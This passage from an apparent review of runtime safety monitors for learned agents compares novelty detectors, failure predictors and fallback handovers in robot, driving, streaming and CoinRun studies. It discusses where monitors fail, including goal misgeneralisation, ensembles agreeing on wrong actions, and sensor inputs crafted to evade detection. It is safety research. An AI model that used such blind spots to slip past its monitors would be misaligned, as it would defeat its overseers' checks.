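Even some timely alarms may not be useful. The replays try later stops first and end at the first one that succeeds, and the grading then treats any earlier alarm as successful too. That is reasonable for a heavy box that the arm has not yet lifted. But with a sliding box, stopping after the gripper has closed might hold the box in place, while stopping earlier would let it keep sliding. All three detectors raised alarms in all 32 harmless episodes with the sliding box. If those alarms had stopped the arm, they might have done so before it caught some of the boxes, causing drops that the policy had avoided.

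Whether it would have done so is unknown, because the detectors never triggered the fallback. The researchers computed alarms from finished episodes and compared them with separate replays. The study therefore did not measure the harm that a needless handover causes, which the break-even condition requires. It also covers only one task and one fallback, which is passive. The threshold stayed at the 99th percentile, and a higher one might have produced slightly fewer timely alarms but far fewer interruptions. Some samples are also small. There were only 12 drops among the boxes near the edge, so one episode changes a detector's rate by eight percentage points.

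A fallback that tries to steer the agent back to safety can fail even when the monitor detects danger accurately. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) tested safety monitors on a robot trained by imitation to pick up sweets. One monitor, a learned function that scores how safe a state is, detected unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987. The robot was meant to recover by moving in whichever direction raised that score. But the score was almost flat in the unsafe region, so it gave no useful direction, and recovery succeeded only 6.9% of the time.

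### Partial follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later work has more often repeated parts of this test than all of it. The 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues measures detection delay, but not the time left before harm. Tests on robots that learn by imitation do grade alarms against failed attempts, but many have loose timing requirements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a detection as correct if the warning comes at any step of a failing attempt, and reports the time of the warning separately. The alarm at step 25 in the invented episode would count as correct, although it came too late to prevent the drop.

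Needless alarms are also a problem in this neighbouring field. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tested detectors fitted only to successful attempts. When real robots started from unfamiliar positions but the thresholds were set using familiar ones, most methods performed worse, and some flagged nearly all the successful attempts as failures. Many of these successes were slow or jerky, however, and the paper suggests that they should perhaps count as failures. *PREFAIL* (2026), which studies robots that lift and place objects, criticises OOD-based methods for declaring failure too early in an attempt.

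### Should a safeguard predict failure instead?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch a network's errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. One network correctly classified 94% of a set of ordinary photographs, 80% when the researchers doubled the brightness, and 38% when they quadrupled it. A monitor that rejected every picture at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

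The researchers also simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was easy because they knew which images they had changed. They measured how many of the network's errors it would catch across 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and it also rejected many correct answers. Six real monitors ranked differently when tested on detecting novelty than when tested on detecting errors, so a developer who picks the best novelty detector may not get the best error detector.

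The argument carries over to agents, but failure is harder to define for them. An error in classifying a photograph is easy to define because each photograph has a correct label. A robot arm usually has no single correct action in a given state, and a poor action at one step may do no harm if the policy recovers at the next. Failure therefore has to be defined by what happens later, and the definition has to cover the harm that the monitor is meant to prevent. A monitor that predicted undelivered boxes would not be expected to flag the 12 or more heavy boxes that the arm dropped and still delivered.

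A companion paper from the same group allows for such differences. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose comparing the future with and without the monitor. For a system f with monitor m, let R^S be the total safety score that follows an input and R^M the total progress on the task. Over n test cases, the safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC) are

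$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^{S}_{f}(x_i)\right)$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^{S}_{f^*}(x_i) - R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right)$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^{M}_{f}(x_i) - R^{M}_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right)$$

where f* is a system that makes no errors. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. The safety gain can be negative, if the monitor's interventions do more harm than they prevent.

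The table below applies these measures to the robot arm to show the trade-off, using a rough calculation from Haider and colleagues' results. The calculation assumes that every timely alarm prevents a drop and that no needless stop causes one. It simplifies lost availability to the share of episodes with a needless stop. All figures are shares of the 500 changed episodes.

| Detector | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
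|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 18% | 22% | 49% |
| LSTM | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| PEDM | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Even under these favourable assumptions, PEDM would stop the arm needlessly almost twice for each drop it prevented. That could be acceptable if a drop were dangerous and a needless stop were only annoying.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used simplified versions of these measures to compare a novelty monitor and an error monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The novelty monitor checks whether simple properties of the image, such as brightness, are within their usual range. The error monitor checks whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity during correct detections. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network was wrong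 about 20% of the time. Each monitor caught errors on about 4% of the images, but the novelty monitor needlessly rejected another 15%, compared with 6.6% for the error monitor.

When the researchers added fog, blur or noise, the novelty monitor caught far more of the errors. These disturbances also affect the network's internal activity, so an error monitor that relies on it becomes less reliable along with the network. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using both monitors, with the novelty monitor first. On ordinary images, running the two together raised the safety gain to 7.1% but reduced availability by 20%.

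### Failure predictors need failures to learn from

Some monitors can be trained without examples of failure. Dario and colleagues fitted their error monitor to correct detections only, and Römer and colleagues likewise use only successful attempts. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure classifier for robots on both successful and failed attempts, so it is open to the common objection that developers don't have examples of the failures they fear most.

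Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, trained such a predictor for reinforcement-learning agents. It uses the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action. Because exact values rarely recur, SMARLA divides the range of Q-values into intervals of width d and treats two states as the same if, for every action, their Q-values fall into the same interval. With d at 0.2, for example, 0.45 and 0.55 fall into the same interval. The monitor records which groups of states the agent has visited so far in the episode. A random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on episodes labelled safe or unsafe, uses this record to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. The alarm sounds when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that probability passes 50%.

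The team tested it on 1,000 new episodes in each of three simulated tasks. A violation occurs when the cart in CartPole leaves its track, the car in Mountain Car crosses the left border, or the car on the highway hits another vehicle.

| Task | Violations | Predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
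| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3.1 |

The first two results are far better than anything in the robot-arm study. In CartPole, the developers could cut the false alarms from 11 to 2 by using the probability itself instead of the upper end of its interval, and still have 96 steps left on average. SMARLA did less well on the highway, where it missed almost a third of the collisions, raised more false alarms than correct ones, and sometimes left only one step to react. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode run to its end, so the test doesn't show whether braking at the alarm would have avoided the crash.

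The comparison with novelty detectors is also uneven, because SMARLA had an easier problem. The test episodes came from the same agents in the same conditions as the labelled ones, with no heavy boxes or other changes. The monitor ignores any group of states missing from the labelled data, whereas a novelty detector would flag it. Ignoring such states worked here because they were rare. A heavy box would leave the robot arm's Q-values unchanged until its weight began to impede the arm's movement.

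The labelled data were also easy to collect because these agents failed often. The CartPole monitor learned from 2,200 episodes, of which 215 were unsafe. If an agent failed in one episode out of 10,000, collecting 215 failures would take about two million episodes. Developers can instead simulate dangerous cases. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to power networks, simulates unusual patterns of demand, solar output and prices, identifies the critical states, and sets the threshold so that the alarm misses only a chosen share of them. Developers then don't have to wait for accidents, but the chosen miss rate holds only for dangers that resemble the simulated ones.

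Training on real failures does not guarantee a better monitor either. *ReAP* (2026) compares SAFE, which is trained on such failures, with two novelty detectors on a physical robot. SAFE's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures and the share of successes classified correctly) was 0.69 for folding cloth, 0.89 for stacking plates and 0.68 for picking up cubes. The better novelty detector for each task scored 0.66, 0.89 and 0.70. This comparison favors novelty detection because it chooses the better detector for each task after the results are known. The detector that matched SAFE on plates scored 0.63 on cubes, and the one that did best on cubes scored 0.72 on plates.

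## Simulations in which the alarm hands over control

In the robot-arm study, no alarm stopped the arm. In a closed-loop test, an alarm triggers the fallback policy during the episode, and the researchers count the harm that follows, including any caused by the handover. This tests the whole break-even condition at once, but researchers need the right comparisons to tell which part of the safeguard produced any benefit.

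### What a fair test compares

Suppose a simulated car makes 1,000 trips in unfamiliar traffic, and its learned policy crashes on 100 of them without a safeguard. The detector hands control to a fallback on 400 trips, and the fallback stops the car and keeps it stopped. The numbers in the table are invented and assume that every handover comes early enough to prevent a crash.

| Control of the car | Crashes | Trips abandoned |
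|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 100 | 0 |
| Fallback alone | 0 | 1,000 |
| Handover on 400 random trips | 60 | 400 |
| Handover when the detector raises an alarm | 20 | 400 |

Only about 40 of the 80 prevented crashes are due to the detector. Stopping the car on 400 random trips would have prevented the other 40, because about 40% of the crashes would have happened on those trips. A test also has to count abandoned trips, because a car that never sets off would score best if only crashes counted.

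Random handovers should also resemble the detector's in number, length and clustering. Researchers can do this by recording the alarm times in one episode and replaying them in another. If the replayed alarms prevent as much harm as the real ones, the detector is no better than a preset schedule of handovers.

The fallback shouldn't have stronger brakes or better sensors than the learned policy, because any gain could then come from the equipment instead of the handover. Researchers should run every comparison in both changed conditions and familiar ones, where handovers can prevent little harm. They should also set the alarm threshold before they see results from the changed conditions.

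### A lorry on the motorway

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) tests a safeguard on a simulated lorry on a three-lane motorway. The detector is the same kind of ten-network ensemble as in the junction study. It bars any of the lorry's ten manoeuvres on which the networks disagree too much, meaning that the coefficient of variation of their estimates exceeds 0.02. This limit was chosen because the value settled at about 0.01 in ordinary traffic. If the detector bars every manoeuvre, the lorry brakes at 4 m/s². The learned policy can also choose this braking, so the fallback adds no new manoeuvre.

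In one test, the lorry was travelling at 25 m/s towards a vehicle that had stopped 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The policy had not encountered a stationary vehicle in training, where every car had a target speed of 15 to 35 m/s. An ordinary agent with a single network braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's average estimate favoured keeping the same speed, which would also have caused a crash. But the networks' disagreement exceeded the limit as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the sensors' 200-metre range, and the lorry braked in time.

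The lorry could have started braking at any point in the first 120 metres after the vehicle came into view and still stopped in time, because stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 78 metres. A lorry that always braked would also have passed this test.

In the second test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle blocked the lorry's own lane. The ensemble's average estimate favoured overtaking, but the disagreement about changing lanes was above 0.025. The disagreement about staying in the lane and braking gently was only about 0.015, so the lorry braked gently in its lane, without needing the fallback, and changed lanes once the fast car had passed. Barring individual actions can be less disruptive than handing over control, because the learned policy still chooses among the remaining ones.

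These tests show that the mechanism can work, but they used hand-picked situations and don't give a collision rate. Hoel and colleagues also switched the safeguard off for the test episodes in ordinary traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how often the lorry would have braked for no reason.

### Collisions at junctions

The junction study that Hoel and colleagues published later in 2020 covers many more episodes. A car approaches a crossing at 10 m/s while one to four other cars drive along the road it has to cross. Three quarters of those cars keep going regardless of what the first car does. The first car decides four times a second whether to go, give way or follow one of the others. If disagreement exceeds 0.2, it falls back to giving way.

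In 100 test episodes with familiar traffic, the trained policy still caused occasional collisions. The safeguard prevented all of them, although a true collision rate of up to about 3% is compatible with that result. The team then had the other cars drive at up to 20 m/s, compared with 8 to 12 m/s in training. The safeguard prevented most of the collisions at these higher speeds, and alarms occurred in more episodes as the traffic got faster.

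The paper shows the collision rates with faster traffic only in a chart, and it doesn't report how many of these episodes timed out. Episodes end after 20 seconds, so a car that waited at the junction until then would count as collision-free even though it never got across.

The fallback also had stronger brakes. It could brake at 10 m/s² immediately, whereas the policy could brake at no more than 5 m/s² and needed a second to reach that. From 10 m/s, the policy therefore needs almost 15 metres to stop and the fallback only 5. If the car has between 5 and 15 metres left, only the fallback can stop in time, however well the policy detects the danger. Giving the policy the stronger brakes might alone have prevented some of the collisions.

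Before one of the collisions in familiar traffic, the networks' disagreement rose sharply while the policy was choosing the wrong actions. With the safeguard on, the car braked early enough to avoid that collision, so better brakes probably don't explain all of the safeguard's benefit.

### A second attempt with equal brakes

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) removed the difference in brakes by limiting their simulated lorry's braking to 3 m/s² under either controller. The lorry has to cross a busy road where obstacles hide some of the traffic. The fallback stops before the junction if it still can, and otherwise carries out the learned policy's action. The team chose this rule because stopping in the middle of the junction could cause more collisions.

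The 2021 detector uses the variance of the networks' estimates instead of dividing their standard deviation by the mean. This avoids the 2020 check's problem with negative means. The new agent also has a second alarm for risk that comes from chance rather than a lack of knowledge.

Suppose that a successful crossing has a return of 10 and a collision has a return of -10. If every network predicts a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a collision, the networks agree, but the predicted return has a variance of 36. More training would not remove this risk, because another car might still appear from behind an obstacle. If half of the networks predict a certain return of 10 and the other half a certain return of 0, each network's prediction has no variance, but the variance between the networks is 25. More training could resolve this disagreement.

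The table shows results in familiar traffic. Each figure is the mean for five separately trained agents, each tested in 1,000 episodes. An episode lasts at most 100 seconds.

| Agent | Collisions | Mean episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, no handovers | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| New ensemble, no handovers | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| With a moderate chance alarm | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| With a strict chance alarm | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
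| With a moderate chance alarm and a disagreement alarm | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the reduction, from 4.0% to 0.9%, came from better training, without any handovers. A study that compared the safeguarded ensemble only with the single network would overstate the safeguard's effect.

The last two rows offer some evidence that the timing of the disagreement alarm matters. Making the moderate chance alarm stricter removed the remaining collisions but lengthened the average episode by about 24 seconds. Adding the disagreement alarm instead also removed them, and lengthened the average episode by less than two seconds. Random extra stops would be unlikely to achieve that. But a collision rate of 0.3% is only about 15 collisions across all five agents, and the team did not test random handovers directly.

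The test in unfamiliar conditions raised the other vehicles' top speed from 15 m/s to as much as 25 m/s. The lorry started near the junction at 7 m/s with a clear view, so that hidden traffic would not affect the result. Without the disagreement alarm, collisions increased significantly as the traffic got faster. With the alarm set to a strict enough limit, collisions fell to almost zero, but more episodes timed out. The paper again gives these rates only in charts.

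The rise in timeouts is hard to judge without results for the fallback alone and for random handovers at the same rate. The fallback alone would stop before the junction and wait, so it would have almost no collisions or successful crossings. A stricter limit moves the safeguarded lorry towards the same result. Random handovers would show how much of the gain comes from waiting at the right moments rather than from waiting more often.

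Developers would also struggle to notice a weak detector before deployment, because an ensemble that does well enough in ordinary tests may still be too small to provide a useful alarm. In familiar traffic, agents with 3, 10 and 30 networks had collision rates of 3.0%, 1.5% and 1.9%, and Hoel and colleagues considered the number of networks to have little effect. In faster traffic, the number of networks and the weight of the random prior functions both strongly affected whether the agent detected dangerous situations.

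Both junction simulations also leave out the risk that sudden braking causes a rear-end collision. The other vehicles all arrive on the crossing road, so none is following the car or lorry when it stops unnecessarily. The simulations therefore probably underestimate the harm each needless handover would cause on a real road.

### Training a more careful driver instead

The same 2021 paper also compares a handover with a policy that is careful from the start. In lighter traffic, an agent trained to maximise its average return learned to drive through the junction at full speed if it saw no other vehicle, and it collided in 10.8% of episodes. Hoel and colleagues then trained an agent with no alarm or fallback to maximise the average of the worst half of its possible outcomes. This agent slowed down where obstacles blocked the view and collided in 0.1% of episodes, but its average episode lasted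 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8.

In heavy traffic, the team compared cautious training with a chance alarm for the same type of agent. An agent trained on the worst tenth of outcomes had a collision rate of 0.2% and an average episode of 45.0 seconds. A standard agent with a suitable alarm had the same collision rate and averaged 39.2 seconds. Developers can also adjust the alarm after training, whereas each new level of caution requires training the agent again.

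Careful training can prepare an agent only for risks that the training includes, so it may not help with a car that drives much faster than any the agent has met. The disagreement alarm may still have an advantage against that kind of danger, but a fair test should compare it with a careful policy as well as a reckless one.

### Video streaming

One test outside driving also ran the fallback on its own. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) added alarms to Pensieve, a learned policy for streaming video. Pensieve chooses the quality of each segment, about four seconds of video, before the viewer's device downloads it. Playback freezes if the quality is too high for the connection, and the picture is needlessly poor if it is too low. The fallback is a simple, widely tested rule called Buffer-Based.

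The score adds up the quality of all the segments and subtracts penalties for freezing and for changes in quality. The team used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Training on one set and testing on another gives 30 combinations in which the test conditions are unfamiliar.

They compared three triggers for the handover:

- The novelty trigger uses a one-class support vector machine on recent network speeds and hands over after three unfamiliar readings in a row.
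- The value trigger uses five networks that estimate the future score of the same policy, and responds when their disagreement becomes unstable.
- The action trigger works the same way, but it compares the choices of five separately trained policies.

A trigger that hands over control more often has an advantage in unfamiliar conditions and a disadvantage in familiar ones. Rotman and colleagues therefore tuned the value and action triggers until the safeguarded system scored as well in familiar conditions as it did with the novelty trigger. This makes the comparison in unfamiliar conditions fairer, because no trigger can score higher there just by handing over more often and lowering scores in familiar conditions.

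In familiar conditions, Pensieve without a safeguard scored highest, the safeguarded versions came second and Buffer-Based came last. The needless handovers therefore measurably lowered the safeguarded versions' scores. In unfamiliar conditions, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

To compare results across networks, the team rescaled each score Q so that random choices score 0 and Buffer-Based scores 1:

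$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{Buffer-Based}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Across the 30 combinations, all three triggers had better mean, median and worst results than Pensieve alone. The novelty trigger had the best mean and the best worst case, while the value trigger had the highest maximum. The action trigger had a slightly better median than the other two, but its mean was below 0, the score for random choices, because it failed badly in a minority of combinations.

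The rescaling can exaggerate such failures when Buffer-Based scores only slightly higher than random choices. If random choices score 100 and Buffer-Based scores 110, a system that scores 50 gets a rescaled score of −5. If Buffer-Based scores 200 instead, the same system gets −0.5. A few combinations with a small gap can therefore dominate the mean.

Rotman and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the action trigger's failures. Separately trained policies may learn different but equally good ways to stream a video, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. The threshold must be high enough to prevent needless handovers in those conditions, so the trigger misses some real changes. The five value networks avoid this problem because they all estimate the results of a single policy.

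The comparison with the fallback alone shows when the safeguard is worth using. Suppose the rescaled scores are as follows:

| System | Familiar network | Unfamiliar network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 1.4 | −2.0 |
| Fallback alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learned policy with safeguard | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With these invented scores, the safeguarded system has the best average if between 50% and about 93% of sessions use a familiar network. The fallback alone is best below that range, and the learned policy alone is best above it. A safeguard that beats the learned policy in unfamiliar conditions may therefore still not be worth using.

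This study did not test random handovers either. Its random baseline chooses the video quality at random, not when to hand over. The result also provides little evidence about physical safety, since a frozen picture does no lasting damage and the fallback can correct a poor choice a few segments later. The novelty trigger activates only after three unfamiliar readings, or about 12 seconds of video, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 240 metres.

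### When the fallback causes the falls

A fallback can easily stop before a junction or stream at a lower quality, but steadying a robot that is about to fall is much harder. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) studied such handovers during training, when a policy makes most of its mistakes. A recovery controller takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt differ too much from those of its normal upright pose. This hand-chosen measure detects poor posture rather than novelty, so it would also react to a dangerous pose that the robot had experienced many times.

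The team tested the method on three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives the average number of falls during training across ten runs. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard training algorithm.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
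| Recovery, with the policy credited for the result | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| The same, with a penalty for each recovery step | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| Training with a limit on falls, without recovery | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On Ant, the second and third methods caused roughly 40% to 50% more falls than training without a recovery controller. SafeExplorer used the same kind of trigger and the same recovery controller, but had 43 times fewer falls than unaided PPO. It differs from the other two methods mainly in what the policy learns from a handover.

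Suppose the policy proposes a risky lunge and the recovery controller steadies the robot instead. The second method records that the lunge led to a steady robot, so the policy may learn to lunge again. SafeExplorer leaves out the recovery controller's steps when calculating which of the policy's own actions to reinforce. It also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only where the recovery succeeded. On Ant, at most two of ten runs reached the team's standard for success without that condition, compared with all ten for SafeExplorer.

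Ant was the hardest case because its recovery controller often failed, so a policy that kept relying on it would keep falling. When Daneshmand and colleagues replayed recoveries from states that a trained policy had reached, the controller succeeded 70% to 91% of the time on Ant, compared with 97% to 100% on the other two robots.

In tests on Walker2D, a two-legged walking robot, even worse recovery controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as unaided PPO, and the robot did not learn its task. With a poor recovery controller, a cautious trigger can easily cause more falls than it prevents. Suppose the unaided robot would fall in 10% of episodes. The trigger hands over control in 60% of episodes, including every one in which the robot would have fallen, and the robot falls in half of the episodes handed over. It then falls in 30% of all episodes.

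Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller separately before using it in training. This takes little compute compared with a full training run, and in the Walker2D case it could have revealed the problem in advance. A closed-loop test is still needed, because a controller that succeeds in nine out of ten attempts can still cause many falls if the trigger activates it constantly.

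The headline reductions in falls also exclude falls during the recovery controller's training. SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. If all the falls from training the controller are counted against a single run, the factors drop to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. They rise again if developers use the same controller for several runs.

After training, the team switched off the recovery controller to find out what the policy had learned for itself. On Ant, the SafeExplorer policy fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for the PPO policy. On Go1, the SafeExplorer policy earned less reward than with the controller on, so it still depended partly on the safeguard. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery controller as a permanent part of the system.

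The results for the method with a limit on falls also show why a safeguard should be compared with more careful training. On HalfCheetah and Ant, this method had about as few falls as SafeExplorer without any handovers, but it earned less reward. On Go1 it failed completely, with more than twice as many falls as PPO. Neither approach was best on every measure across all three robots.

### Learning when to call an expert

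A fallback can also be an expert that can finish the task. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of the handover as something an agent should learn. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "Yield and Request Control"), provides simulated experts in a range of environments. Asking for help often uses significant resources, so the agent has to decide when it is worth it.

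The agent trains without an expert and first encounters both the expert and the changes to the environment during the test. This resembles cases where developers finish a policy before they know who or what will supervise it, but the agent has more difficulty learning when to hand over control.

The break-even condition shows why the choice of expert matters. Let q be the probability, at a given moment, that the learned policy will cause harm if it stays in control. As before, r is the probability that the fallback prevents that harm, and h is the probability that a needless handover causes harm. If other costs are negligible, a handover pays when

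$$q > \frac{h}{r+h}$$

For an expert with an r of 95% and an h of 0.1%, the agent should hand over as soon as the danger exceeds about 0.1%. For a clumsy recovery controller with an r of 50% and an h of 20%, it should wait until the danger exceeds about 29%. So even a perfect estimate of the danger would not be enough to set the threshold. Danesh and colleagues propose a new validation method for cases where developers must choose how the agent will ask for help before it has interacted with the expert.

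## Experiments in which the dangerous situation looks familiar

If a detector gives a dangerous situation the same score as a safe one, no threshold can separate them. A different statistic sometimes solves the problem, as DEXTER's did for most noise correlated over time. But no statistic can respond to information missing from the detector's inputs, and a novelty score gives no warning when an agent does an ordinary part of its job badly.

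### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

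In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal. Missing a coin is harmless, but they argue that this type of failure can be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents.

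The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

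A detector has few differences to detect in CoinRun. Until the coin comes into view, the frames look just like those in training. After that, the only new feature is that the coin has no wall beside it. Suppose each pixel of a typical 64 × 64 frame differs by 0.1 from the nearest stored frame. The squared differences add up to about 41. A misplaced coin that covers 16 pixels and differs by 0.8 in each raises the total to about 51. If ordinary totals range from 30 to 60 because backgrounds and monsters vary, the frame with the misplaced coin falls within the normal range.

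A dynamics model doesn't help either, because the character runs, jumps and falls exactly as before. The first clear anomaly comes after the agent has missed the coin, at the end wall, where the episode used to end and now continues.

### Why several networks can agree on the wrong action

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents they trained separately from different random starting points. The members of an ensemble of such agents would probably all run past the coin. Suppose five networks estimate the return from doing so at 9.6, 9.7, 9.7, 9.7 and 9.8, when the real return is 0. Their coefficient of variation is about 0.007, well below even the strict limit of 0.02 in the motorway study.

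*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) suggests why networks trained separately may still rely on the same features. In one experiment, classifiers trained on artificial data could use either a simple, noisy feature or more complex features that predicted the answer better. All the networks used only the simple feature and got the same cases wrong, so combining them did not help. When the data contained several equally simple features, different networks used different ones, and the ensemble did better. By analogy, the members of an ensemble in CoinRun might disagree if the coin were about as easy to learn as the direction.

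More training data of the same kind would not help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that this type of uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In their test with an image classifier, uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. Training on thousands more levels with the coin at the end could likewise make the members of an ensemble agree more strongly on running right.

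*Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes training networks to agree on the training data and disagree on unfamiliar data. In CoinRun, one network might then head for the coin and another for the wall. But this method needs examples of the unfamiliar data during training, which developers don't have for a change they haven't foreseen.

Detectors that measure distance between a network's internal features have a related weakness, because they cannot separate two inputs if the network gives them identical features. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.537. Plaut and colleagues analyse methods that transfer a mentor's advice between similar states. These methods would also go wrong if similarity were measured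 using features that don't represent the coin.

A detector will also fail to flag falsified sensor inputs that someone has chosen to match the statistics it checks.

### Asking a mentor for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could avoid missing the coin by asking for help. The mentor was a second agent, which had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose its action for that one step. The team ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared seven signals:

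- Five measured the agent's uncertainty about its action. They used the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the chosen action, the raw network output behind each of these, and the entropy (the spread) of all the probabilities.
- Two used Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to pack ordinary data into a tight sphere and scores new data by their distance from its centre. One version received the game image and the other the agent's internal features.

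The team set the thresholds at percentiles of each signal in the training levels. With an uncertainty threshold that would trigger a request on 20% of training steps, the agent also asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The rates matched just as closely at other percentiles. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed how often the agent was uncertain enough to ask.

With any of the five uncertainty signals, the agent reached the coin more often when it could ask for help than when it acted alone, even if it asked very rarely. No signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. Asking this late can still help in CoinRun because the agent can sometimes turn back, but many real mistakes are irreversible.

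Deep SVDD did better, especially with the agent's internal features. But at the same rate of requests, an agent that asked at random times did about as well as one that used either version of Deep SVDD, and significantly better than one that used the uncertainty signals. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, when the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin. The benefit therefore seems to come from the mentor rather than the detectors.

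Random requests for help are still a poor safeguard against brief dangers. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has only about a 41% chance of asking at least once during a critical period of five steps, and one step of help may not be enough.

To find out how much better the timing could be, the team trained two further rules directly on levels with randomly placed coins. Developers could not do this for an unforeseen change. Both rules did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The table shows how often each rule asked for help:

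| Input to the rule | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule that used the image learned to trigger a request for help when the coin was in view. The rule that used the agent's internal features tended to trigger one near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin.

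Langosco and colleagues found similar evidence in the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The networks could still represent the coin in a form that neither test detects.

In 2025, Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods of asking for help in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The ranking of the detectors also changed, with simple uncertainty scores significantly outperforming Deep SVDD in ten environments. The benchmark's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels rather than the position of the coin, so it does not repeat the test of goal misgeneralisation.

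### Failures in ordinary conditions

An agent can also fail in situations that its training covered. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers often misclassify even some of their own training data.

The same problem can affect the data used to fit a detector. Suppose a robot arm drops its box in 1% of ordinary episodes, and developers fit a detector to all their recordings. The detector then learns to treat the moments before a drop as normal. Römer and colleagues avoid this by fitting their detector only to successful attempts, which helps only if failed attempts start to look different before the harm occurs.

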